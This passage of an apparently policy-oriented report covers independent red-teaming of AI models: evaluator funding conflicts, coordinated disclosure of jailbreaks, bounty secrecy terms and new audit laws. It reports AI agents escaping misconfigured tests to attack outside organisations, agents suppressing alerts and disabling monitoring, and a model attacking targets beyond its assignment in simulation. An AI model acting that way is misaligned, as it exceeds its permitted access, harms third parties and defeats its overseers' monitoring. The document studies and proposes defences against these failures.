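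It also doesn't remove every reason to please the companies. METR disclosed in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that it had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety, though it stood by its conclusions. Readers choosing between developers may therefore have lost the comparison they needed. One reader commented that the companies could have silently left the exercise at any time, and that METR needed the relationship more than they did. In the model, *V* would then be the value of next year's access instead of next year's fee.

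Donors can have interests of their own. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that METR ultimately depended on money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation holds shares in Anthropic. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* relayed the claim without checking it. Moskovitz said he got no personal benefit from the shares. METR's published list of supporters, which is incomplete, doesn't name Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, the two philanthropic bodies in Bass's account. Even if they did fund METR, that would not show that the money changed a finding. METR could answer much of the criticism by listing every large donor and any stake the donor holds in a company METR assesses.

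Other nonprofits accept developers' fees within limits. FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, caps revenue from for-profit developers at 10 per cent of its annual total, according to its policy, *We are committed to transparency*. It charges them market rates where practical, so that donors do not subsidise private companies. Under this cap, no developer can bankrupt the group by leaving, although members of a particular team could still lose their jobs if a contract ended.

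Transluce, a nonprofit, also seeks donations. Developers have used its tools to help align models, including Anthropic's Claude 4. Sharing such tools may make models safer, but Transluce should disclose when it assesses a model that its tools helped align.

Commercial firms depend on customers and investors. Goodfire, for example, now examines OpenAI's models, and Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor, took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025. Investors' money may let Goodfire survive the loss of a client, but investors will expect the business to grow. Vals AI, a for-profit firm that builds industry-specific benchmarks, grew from eight employees to about 30 in 2026 and announced a $40 million round in August, CNBC reports.

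Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its embedded work. It acknowledged that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation and said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. However, according to NPR, the two companies' press releases did not address whether Accenture's other business with Anthropic could be a conflict of interest.

### Late disclosure over FrontierMath

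A dispute over a mathematics benchmark shows why the date of disclosure matters. In November 2024 the nonprofit Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of hundreds of very difficult problems written by mathematicians. Epoch kept most of them unpublished so that developers could not train models on the answers. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25 per cent of the problems, while earlier models had solved no more than 2 per cent.

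Epoch updated its paper the same day to acknowledge OpenAI's support. In January 2025 a contractor on the project complained publicly that many contributors had not known about that support. OpenAI also turned out to have had access to most of the problems and solutions. Tamay Besiroglu, one of Epoch's leaders, admitted that the organisation should have been more open. He said its agreement had barred it from revealing the partnership until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had promised verbally not to train on the problems.

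There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke that promise. Epoch later tested the released version of o3, which solved about 10 per cent of the problems. This result does not prove cheating, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced, and the two tests used different amounts of computing and different sets of problems.

The late disclosure still did harm. Mathematicians had contributed without knowing who would see their work, and some might have refused if they had known. Rival developers had no comparable access to the problems. Readers of the November announcement could not take the sponsorship into account, because the sponsor controlled when they would learn of it. This case involved a benchmark, but a confidential sponsor of a red-team exercise could delay disclosure in the same way.

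Epoch AI's *Our funding* now commits the organisation to disclosing industry sponsorship and data-access agreements. It lists OpenAI's support for FrontierMath and paid work for Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic. It also reports that Epoch invests part of its funds in AI and semiconductor stocks. Epoch gives the amounts of most large donations but not the fees for these contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much income it would lose if OpenAI stopped funding it.

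ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* explains that Canada's AI Safety Institute wants evaluators to flag any potential conflict of interest. Disclosure takes almost no effort and should be routine, but it can make biased advice worse. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of coins in a jar with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Advisers who earned more when the estimates were high exaggerated more if they had to disclose this, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Disclosure is therefore a poor substitute for removing the conflict.

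### Remedies and what they cost

Each of the main remedies removes a different reason to please the developer.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled fund, with money from several developers or donors | No single developer can cut off a tester's fee | Contributors may give too little or leave, and the fund's managers may favour testers they know |
| Compulsory levy on developers | Developers cannot withhold the money | It needs legislation and an agency to collect it, and a flat charge would hurt small developers most |
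| Assignment by a regulator | Developers cannot shop for a lenient tester | The regulator needs expert staff, and may choose a tester who lacks the right skills |
| Rotation of testers | A tester has less to gain from keeping one client happy, and fresh people see the system | Each new team spends time learning the system, and small fields have few replacements |
| Cooling-off period before a tester can join a company it assessed | Testers cannot soften a report in the hope of an immediate job | Recruitment becomes harder, and testers may want higher pay |
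| Ban on selling other services to the developer | A test cannot put a larger contract at risk | Some of the most capable firms will decline to test, and the others may charge more |

Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* describes a partial model for a pooled fund. The nonprofit, which technology companies helped to found, treats its main corporate funding as general support that donors cannot earmark, to limit their influence on its agenda. A similar rule would stop a developer from buying a particular test, but the developer could still give less after a year of unfavourable reports. Multi-year commitments would help, as would barring developers from voting on who gets the money.

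The German inspection association TÜV had a stronger incentive to be strict. Koivula and Tlaie trace TÜV to a fatal boiler explosion at a brewery in 1865, after which more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. Because the association might have to pay for damage caused by a faulty boiler it had passed, its members shared an interest in strict inspections. AI developers that merely split the cost of testing would not have this reason to want a strict tester.

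Even a low levy could raise a lot of money. To use invented figures again, a 0.1 per cent levy on a developer with $50 billion in revenue would raise $50 million a year, more than three times the contributions METR received in 2024. The harder problem is that a government that collects the money can also cut a tester's budget for embarrassing a favoured company.

Neither a fund nor a levy determines who chooses the tester. Fathom has proposed that governments license evaluation organisations, which would help exclude incompetent ones. But if developers could choose freely among the licence holders, they could still pick the most lenient. To prevent this, the regulator would have to assign testers or at least limit developers to a very short list.

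Official selection does not remove commercial conflicts either. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that in February 2025 the US government's AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator, although Scale's main business was supplying training data to AI companies. Four months later Meta bought a 49 per cent stake in Scale. A ban on evaluators selling other services would have excluded Scale from the start, but the government would also have lost access to Scale's technical staff. To prevent the conflict created by Meta's stake, the government would also have needed a rule about who may own an evaluator.

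Cooling-off periods have a similar gap. They apply to the jobs testers take afterwards, but Koivula and Tlaie point out that testers who come from AI companies may still hold shares they cannot yet sell. Barring these testers from working on their former employer's models would be fair, but could exclude some of the people who understand those models best.

Without waiting for a regulator, the makers of the furniture chatbot could pay a retail trade association a fixed fee before the test starts and let it pick the testers. The association should choose next year's testers too, because a testing firm that has already been paid may still hope for another contract.

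## Reporting flaws and publishing findings

A tester who finds a serious flaw must decide whom to tell and when. The developer needs to know so it can fix the flaw. Customers may want to stop using the product, and other developers' products may have the same flaw. But if criminals learn of the flaw before it is fixed, the report can cause harm. The usual compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw and publishes after an agreed delay.

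### The steps from report to publication

Suppose a university group discovers that the furniture shop's chatbot occasionally gives out another customer's address. The group first sends the software company a report that describes the failure, explains how to repeat it and identifies exactly what failed. Developers told Longpre and colleagues, who built the flaw-reporting system FLARE-AI, that a report needs to give the model, its version, how the tester reached it and, because laws differ between countries, the tester's location. Most of the 12 reporting systems the team surveyed asked only for the model's name or left the other details to an open text box.

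The company should then acknowledge the report, say who is dealing with it and give a date for its next reply. Otherwise the group can't tell whether engineers are fixing the flaw or nobody has seen the report.

Next, the company tries to reproduce the failure, which is often harder than with ordinary software because a model's answers vary. Cattell and Ghosh (2024) give this as one reason to adapt coordinated disclosure for machine learning, where a flaw has to meet a standard of statistical evidence. If the chatbot leaks an address in 2 per cent of attempts, an engineer who tries 20 times has a 67 per cent chance of seeing no leak, and may close the report as a false alarm. The engineer would need about 150 attempts to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a leak. The group should therefore report how many times it tried as well as how many times it succeeded.

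After the fix, the company has to test again, with about as many attempts as before. The university group should also retest with new wording, because the company may have blocked only the prompts in the report.

The group publishes its findings last. It can describe the flaw, how often it occurred, which versions had it, and when the company received the report and fixed it. The group should leave out any prompt that still works on another product.

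### What happened with software

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has accepted reports of software flaws since 1988. It contacts the companies involved, helps arrange repairs and then publishes advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, recall that people who found flaws traditionally kept them from the public for a few months but could tell other affected parties privately in the meantime, so no single company could suppress a finding.

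This arrangement depends partly on companies knowing that publication will follow. In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010) used records from CERT/CC and the security website SecurityFocus to study how quickly companies released fixes. They estimated that disclosure raised the chance of a fix at any given moment by nearly two and a half times.

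Suppose, for example, that half of all undisclosed flaws are repaired within 90 days, and that the daily chance of repair stays constant. If disclosure multiplied that chance by 2.5, half of disclosed flaws would be repaired within 36 days. The share repaired by day 30 would rise from 21 to 44 per cent.

Arora and colleagues also found that companies responded faster to severe flaws and to flaws that CERT/CC had disclosed. A respected intermediary may therefore help, but CERT/CC may have chosen flaws that companies would have taken more seriously anyway. The study measured how quickly companies fixed flaws, not how many attacks occurred, so it cannot show that early publication made users safer.

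A developer that runs an AI model on its own servers can change it for every user at once, which is an advantage over many of these software companies, whose customers often have to install repairs themselves. The developer loses this advantage if it has released the model for others to download, because it cannot recall the copies.

### Why AI flaws are harder to handle

One flaw may affect many companies, so a finder may need to warn several developers as well as the businesses that build products on their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe research by one of them that found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of harmful requests, in two of four leading models. The attacks combined simple, public techniques. Nicholas Carlini, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told a 2024 workshop that it was unclear whom to tell about a flaw in a model's API,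 since every company using the API would have the same problem. Stanford HAI reports that he said his own procedure was to write a paper and post it online.

A fix may also be partial. More training might reduce the share of conversations in which a model leaks an address from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent, but a million similar conversations would still produce about 2,000 leaks. The problem may return in the model's next version. A claim that a developer has fixed a flaw should include the date, the model version and the remaining failure rate.

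According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, Google has argued that disclosure programmes are the wrong solution for jailbreaks because repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. They disagree, noting that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks after a few examples. Google may be right about the hardest flaws, but people still need a proper place to report them, even if slow repairs mean that reports stay open for longer.

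Almost everyone would call a leaked address a flaw, but people may disagree about whether a chatbot that flatters its users is harmful. Academics told Longpre and colleagues that flattery or subtle misinformation can seem minor in one conversation and still do serious damage across society. Developers usually grade reports themselves, often against unpublished standards, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that a flaw one company rates as most severe might barely interest another.

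An independent panel could settle some of these disputes. Ghosh told the 2024 workshop that the framework he had helped design included an adjudication process and fuller documentation of what each model is meant to do. Anthropic has published a severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. A shared scale should make grades easier to compare, though developers may still grade their own models leniently.

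Attackers can use a jailbreak as soon as a researcher publishes the full prompt. It often takes skill to turn the description of a software flaw into a working attack, but a jailbreak may be nothing more than text to copy and paste.

### Sending one report to everyone affected

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws and rules of conduct for testers. It also called on developers to accept reports about many kinds of harm and to protect good-faith testers from legal action. Finally, it called for a shared system to deliver each report to everyone affected. FLARE-AI is an attempt to build the form and the delivery system.

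The survey behind FLARE-AI covered 12 existing systems for reporting AI flaws, whose forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems allowed anonymous reports, and many researchers did not know that developers had their own reporting channels. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers published reports or shared them with competitors. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) say that a researcher who wanted to warn a dozen organisations could spend a day or more filling in forms.

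FLARE-AI begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already harmed anyone, whether someone malicious could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the report involves such material, the system directs the reporter to the proper authorities and does not accept the evidence, which may be illegal even to possess. Otherwise, the answers determine which further questions appear. Six fields are compulsory, and reporters can choose to fill in up to 30. This is a compromise between people who find flaws, who wanted a short form, and developers, who wanted enough detail to act on.

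The reporter can download the finished report or choose who receives it. The system suggests recipients based on the models and the type of flaw. These recipients can include Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, home of CERT/CC, which can then coordinate repairs among the affected companies, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

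FLARE-AI has produced few results so far. Between June and August 2025, its team consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, mostly in North America and Europe. Security researchers used early versions to report real flaws they had already found, and complained about confusing terms and the lack of an "unknown" option. The team fixed these problems but has not yet measured whether the system leads to more reports or faster repairs. When it launched as a demonstration on 1 July 2026, it could deliver reports to only a few organisations.

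Barton-Cooper and Gleave want to go further and create an independent clearing house. It would take reports all year, grade them by a common standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and help finders publish after an agreed period. It would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so groups like his would benefit from clearer rules.

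The clearing house's collection of unpatched jailbreaks would be an obvious target for thieves. FLARE-AI avoids this by not storing reports centrally, but as a result nobody has a complete record of which developers ignored reports. A clearing house could reduce the risk by deleting each prompt once the jailbreak is fixed and keeping only the dates and grades.

### Who publishes what

The different kinds of tester have developed different habits of publication:

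| Who does the testing | What they usually publish | What they often leave out | Who chooses the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | A summary in a system card | Most individual attacks, and details of unrepaired flaws | The developer |
| Nonprofit evaluator with inside access | Findings and the terms of the work | Material that the developer redacts | The evaluator and developer, by negotiation |
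| Academic | Methods, counts and often data | Attacks that still work | The researchers and the journal or conference |
| Journalist or campaign group | Examples, with the company's reply | Details that could endanger readers | The newsroom or group, after asking for comment |
| Hobbyist | A prompt or screenshot, often within hours | Failed attempts, which many never record | The hobbyist |
| Bounty participant | Whatever the sponsor permits | Potentially everything | The sponsor |

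Developers can choose the most flattering true statement. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as "significantly more robust to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol", based on its own offline tests and a programme of internal and external testing. That helps a customer choose between the two models, but to judge how easy Astra still is to attack, the customer would also need to know how many attacks were attempted, how many succeeded and which flaws remained.

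A journalist's request for comment resembles coordinated disclosure, but it may not give the company enough time to fix the flaw before publication. A chance to reply may be enough for a story about bad advice to teenagers. If the story reveals a way to extract strangers' addresses, the newsroom should also ask how long a fix will take.

Some hobbyists post their findings immediately because they don't know where to send a report, and others because they object to the terms. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given dangerous guidance on chemical weapons. He received only an automated response.

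### Bounties that require silence

Developers sometimes pay people who find jailbreaks related to biological weapons, but may bar them from discussing what they found. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) opened for applications on 23 April and offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer all five of the program's biological safety questions. OpenAI vetted the participants and placed "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications" under a non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI (2026) later raised the reward to $50,000 and said that only GPT-5.6 would be in scope after 27 July.

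Anthropic also forbids participants in its bounty for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from disclosing jailbreaks without its express consent, even after it has fixed them, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. They add that neither company's terms clearly allow a participant to warn another developer whose model has the same flaw.

There are good reasons to keep the prompts and the model's answers secret, perhaps permanently. It is much harder to justify secrecy about whether a flaw existed, how serious it was and how long the repair took. OpenAI's wording also covers communications, so a participant whose report the company rejected might be unable to explain the dispute in public.

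Anthropic has shown that less restrictive terms are possible. Its unpaid programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 requires no non-disclosure agreement. Participants can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic became more open because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model over its cyber capabilities. That may be part of the explanation, but a company also has more reason to be cautious about instructions for a biological weapon than about cybersecurity jailbreaks.

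Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that bounty agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers confidential but let participants describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a reasonable time has passed. The agreements would also let participants inform governments and other affected developers. These changes would protect the dangerous material without giving the sponsor sole control over what the public learns.

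### The unpublished federal study

Public bodies can also withhold findings. Wired reported in August 2025 that NIST had never published a completed report on the October 2024 exercise in which teams attacked companies' office software. Wired said the teams had found 139 new ways to make the systems misbehave. According to its unnamed sources, NIST withheld the report and several other documents because it feared a clash with the incoming Trump administration.

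The decision not to publish is better established than the reason for it, which comes from anonymous accounts. The organisers' paper gave no count of the flaws either. Without the findings, other developers lost a chance to check their products for the same problems. A government sponsor may have no commercial reason to withhold findings, but its officials may still face pressure from their political superiors. Participants in such exercises should ask in advance for a publication date and for the right to publish their own results if the sponsor misses it.

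### Whether to publish at once

People who favour immediate publication argue that delay mainly protects the developer. Customers keep using a faulty product without knowing it, while criminals may already have found the flaw. Publicity also tends to speed up repairs. People who favour delay reply that most criminals have probably not found the flaw, and that publication would reveal it to them.

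When a tester should publish a flaw depends largely on whether anyone could exploit it. If the furniture chatbot tells parents that a tall wardrobe doesn't need fixing to the wall, the tester should publish that answer immediately, because it gives an attacker almost nothing and a warning could prevent an accident. If a prompt makes the chatbot reveal addresses, the case for waiting is strong.

A simple model shows how strong. Let *u* be the chance that attackers are using the flaw on any given day while it is secret, and *v* the chance after publication. Let *k* be the number of times faster that the developer makes a repair because of the publicity. If each day of attacks does the same amount of harm, publication reduces the expected harm only if

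*v*/*k* < *u*.

If *k* is 2.5, roughly the figure from the software study, and attackers are certain to use a published prompt, *v*/*k* is 0.4. Publishing the prompt would help only if there was already more than a 40 per cent chance that attackers were using it. Suppose a warning without the prompt raised their chance of using the flaw to only 20 per cent. The warning would be worthwhile if *u* was above 8 per cent, or above 13 per cent if it made the repair 1.5 times faster rather than 2.5.

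Nobody will know these numbers exactly, but they are a reason to publish a warning before the method. A warning also lets customers protect themselves, a benefit that isn't included in the model.

### A flaw shared by three developers

Suppose the university group finds that the same prompt extracts addresses from chatbots made by three companies: Birch, Cedar and Ash, which supplies the furniture shop. The group reports the flaw to all three on the same day and proposes to publish after 90 days. It doesn't enter Ash's bug bounty first, because a confidentiality clause might stop it from warning the other two.

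By day 30, Ash has repaired its chatbot, and the group has confirmed that the prompt no longer works on it. Birch has reproduced the flaw and asked for another 45 days. Cedar has not replied. Publishing the prompt now because of Cedar's silence would put Birch's customers at risk, but simply waiting would leave the shops that use Cedar's chatbot exposed without knowing it.

The group should try another contact at Cedar and send the report to CERT/CC. It could also privately warn the shops it knows use Cedar's chatbot. Those shops could turn off order lookups without seeing the prompt. Ash should delay announcing its repair, since the news might lead attackers to try the same attack on its rivals. If criminals appeared to be using the flaw already, the group should publish a warning on day 30 that leaves out the prompt.

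By day 90 Birch has fixed its chatbot too, but Cedar still has not replied. Further delay would let Cedar keep the flaw secret by ignoring its email. The group should give Cedar a final week's notice, then publish the failure rates, the dates of the two repairs and a record of its attempts to reach Cedar. It should still withhold the prompt from the public, because it works on Cedar's chatbot, but should give it to CERT/CC.

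Naming Cedar carries some risk, because attackers will know where to look and may work out the prompt. But Cedar's customers will also know about the flaw, and they can switch the feature off that day. The group could reasonably have agreed to wait for Birch if Birch had needed two more weeks and could show a partial repair, but Cedar has given the group no such reason to wait.

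## Making developers and testers answer for what they do

Cedar could ignore the university group's emails because nobody could make it reply. The group could embarrass the company and customers could leave, but neither could order it to fix the flaw. Testers can escape the consequences of their work too. If the group had crashed Cedar's order system while looking for the flaw, Cedar could at least have complained to the university, but it would have had nobody to complain to if an anonymous hobbyist had done it.

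### What the new rules require of developers

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers that sign the safety chapter agree to let qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for risks such as help with chemical weapons. There are two exceptions. A developer can skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as an earlier one whose risks it has already assessed. It can also skip the test if it searched early and found no qualified evaluator, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty.

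The first exception is the more worrying because the developer makes the comparison, so it can use its own judgement to avoid a check on that judgement. The code is voluntary, but the underlying AI Act is binding, and companies that refuse to sign the code must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. The law requires large developers of the most advanced models to undergo a yearly audit from 2028, conducted by competent auditors who are financially independent of them (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, 2026). The auditor assesses whether each developer is complying with its own safety framework, according to *Newsom’s big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios report reprinted by Ya Libnan.

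An audit of this kind only checks whether a developer kept its commitments, so a developer with weak commitments can pass. The outsiders who rated developers' frameworks found many phrases such as "may consider" in them. Under such wording, a company could consider an outside red-team exercise, decide against it and still pass the audit. A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further and require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. Anthropic has backed it, and OpenAI has backed a narrower version. The interval matters because leading laboratories release a new model about every two months on average, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so a yearly audit would happen only once in about six releases.

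California passed two AI laws in September 2026. SB 813 lets the state designate "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 sets up a register of AI auditors. Neither law requires AI companies to undergo an audit, so the headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is misleading. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) explicitly rules out such a requirement, and a press release from the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, calls the framework voluntary.

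Companies do get some reward for volunteering. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. But an audit could also count against a company that ignored its warnings.

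SB 813 also lets companies pay their verifiers at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. That rules out the most direct kind of bribe, but a company can still choose its verifier and decide whether to rehire it, as the polluting factories in Gujarat did with their auditors.

The White House Accord, which six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still have some effect, since OpenAI linked its four evaluator pilots to it. Kalkar and colleagues fear that it will devalue independent verification by endorsing self-regulation by developers.

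The table compares the five instruments. A dash marks a term that these accounts do not give.

| Instrument | Who is tested | By whom | From when | What becomes public | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Signatories' most capable models | Qualified independent evaluators, with two exceptions | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce a risk | For breaches of the AI Act, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
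| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Competent, financially independent auditors | 2028, then yearly | — | — |
| California SB 813 | Companies that volunteer | Verifiers that the state has designated | Criteria due by May 2027 | The criteria, with no duty to publish audit results | A verifier can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | Companies that commission an audit of compliance with state law | Registered auditors only | Register due by December 2027, compulsory from January 2029 | The auditor's details, while the audit report goes to the company | An auditor can lose its registration and face referral to the Attorney General |
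| White House Accord | Six signatories | Outside auditors | Signed September 2026 | — | None in law |

The European rules state most clearly who must act on a finding. The European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. In California, the auditor's report must list repairs for any deficiencies, but it goes to the company that commissioned the audit, which doesn't have to make the repairs unless another law requires them.

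California may soon require more of developers. In the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom cited recent cases of AI agents defeating companies' security protocols and brought forward several deadlines in the two laws. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026), he also asked for advice by 16 November on whether to require outside verification of developers' safety reports, on-site auditors and an emergency "kill switch" for the most advanced models.

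Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California's standards would clash with national and international ones still being prepared. OpenAI supported the bills and called for mandatory national requirements. A company that sells the same chatbot in 50 states could fairly object to 50 kinds of audit. SB 813 partly addresses this objection by requiring the state to accept audits that satisfy substantially similar requirements elsewhere.

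The threshold for government action could matter more than the number of audits. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic has offered to Congress. The bill would have the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Under such a rule, officials could receive an accurate report that a chatbot was giving teenagers dangerous advice and have no power to act on it.

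### California's suit against OpenAI

Courts can act without waiting for an audit law. On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. It alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, monitored its experiments poorly and misled the public about safety.

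The case centres on the Hugging Face attack, which began as a test. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous, and had done so in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

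OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports, the independent reports it had published and its stronger safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). This is a reasonable objection to using one lawsuit to set standards for a whole industry, but it does not address the claim that OpenAI misled people about its own tests.

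The gap between 80 and 27 may have an innocent explanation, such as the investigators' questions defining an incident more broadly. But the higher figure emerged only after the state opened an investigation and, on 30 September, served a subpoena. METR's researchers had no subpoena power when they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. In his order, Newsom asks whether developers should have to report a wider range of incidents in which they lose control of a model. A clear rule requiring this would leave companies less freedom to choose which incidents to count.

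California wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The total depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted 80 incidents once each, the two defendants would owe up to $400,000 between them, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled users, they would owe up to $5 billion. Orders about how OpenAI must run its tests might have more effect than either penalty.

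The suit could also lead other developers to publish less, because Bonta cited OpenAI's own report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its research on how hard capable models are to supervise. Courts and legislators could reduce that risk by being more lenient with developers that disclose problems promptly and by treating concealment as a separate, more serious offence.

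The case is at an early stage, and the state has yet to prove its allegations. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) reports that British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report violent activity on ChatGPT by a person who later carried out a school shooting. At least eight other American states have sued over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users. California's suit is unusual because much of the alleged danger came from the testing, whereas the other suits concern harm from a product on sale.

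### When a test harms somebody else

OpenAI set up the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. The attack lasted about two and a half days, and the intruders accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI has since said it is building more isolated test environments, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring.

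Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. Harmful software from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. By then it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

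Several of these cases involved a contractor. According to an ITPro headline, "misconfigurations" by the testing firm Irregular led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. One firm may serve several developers, so a mistake in its standard set-up can cause problems for all of them. Developers therefore have a reason to warn each other about faulty tests as well as faulty models.

A badly configured test explains how a model could reach the outside world, but not why it attacked somebody once it got there. METR found that the agents involved in the Hugging Face incident had recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. The test's designers and the model's developer may therefore both have something to fix.

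Testers can study this behaviour without putting anyone else at risk. In September, UK AISI reported on a version of GPT-6 Astra that it had tested before release with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off. In simulation, the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A simulation may miss some of what a model would do on the real internet, but it makes sense to use one first to check whether the model stays within its instructions.

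Suppose the maker of the furniture chatbot hires a security firm, which accidentally connects the test copy to the shop's real payment system. The chatbot then refunds £30,000 and cancels 200 orders. The contract between the maker and the security firm may settle which of them pays in the end. But the shop may have no contract with the security firm, and the customers whose orders were cancelled have none with either company.

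The developer should answer to these outsiders first, because it commissioned the test and knows which systems the chatbot can reach. It can then recover any compensation it pays from the contractor if the contractor was at fault. Having to answer first would give the developer a reason to check the contractor's work before the test starts. The two companies should also agree in writing who watches the test, who can stop it, and how soon they must tell anyone it affects.

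If the security firm had been working uninvited, it would have had to pay the cost itself. A tester's good faith is a sound reason not to sue them for revealing an embarrassing flaw, but it doesn't cover the shop's losses. Testers who can't afford to pay for an accident should avoid systems where one could be expensive.

### When the tester is wrong

Testers also do harm by reaching the wrong conclusion. A false alarm is fairly easy to correct. Holding a tester responsible for missing a real flaw is harder, since even a thorough search can miss one. Punishing every miss would encourage testers to report trivial problems as serious, or to refuse difficult work.

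Punishing testers for searching poorly is fairer than punishing them for missing a flaw. SB 813 takes roughly this approach. When California decides whether to suspend a verifier, it must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, false statements, conflicts of interest, inadequate records, lapses in cybersecurity and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's competence. Good records are especially useful because they show others what the verifier tried and where it stopped.

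Kalkar and colleagues propose a more elaborate system. An oversight body would review a verifier's work, choosing some cases at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had made a credible complaint. If a conclusion lacked support, the verifier would have to repeat the analysis or do more tests at its own expense. A verifier that failed seriously or repeatedly would get no new work and could lose its licence. Individual evaluators would also take practical tests, some of them given unannounced during ordinary assignments.

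The licence would cover particular kinds of work, so a verifier approved to assess classroom tutors could not automatically assess cyberattacks. Each finding would apply only to a particular version and use of a system, so a good report on the furniture chatbot would not cover a bank's use of the same underlying model to approve loans. A company could not pass by withholding necessary information, because the verifier could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion.

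Under the proposal, verifiers would supply "evidence, not verdicts", and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to act on it. The advantage is that a red team, which may be good at finding flaws but has no public mandate, would not decide whether a product stays on sale. But evidence changes little if everyone who receives it can wait for somebody else to act. A law that adopts this principle should name the official who must respond and set a deadline.

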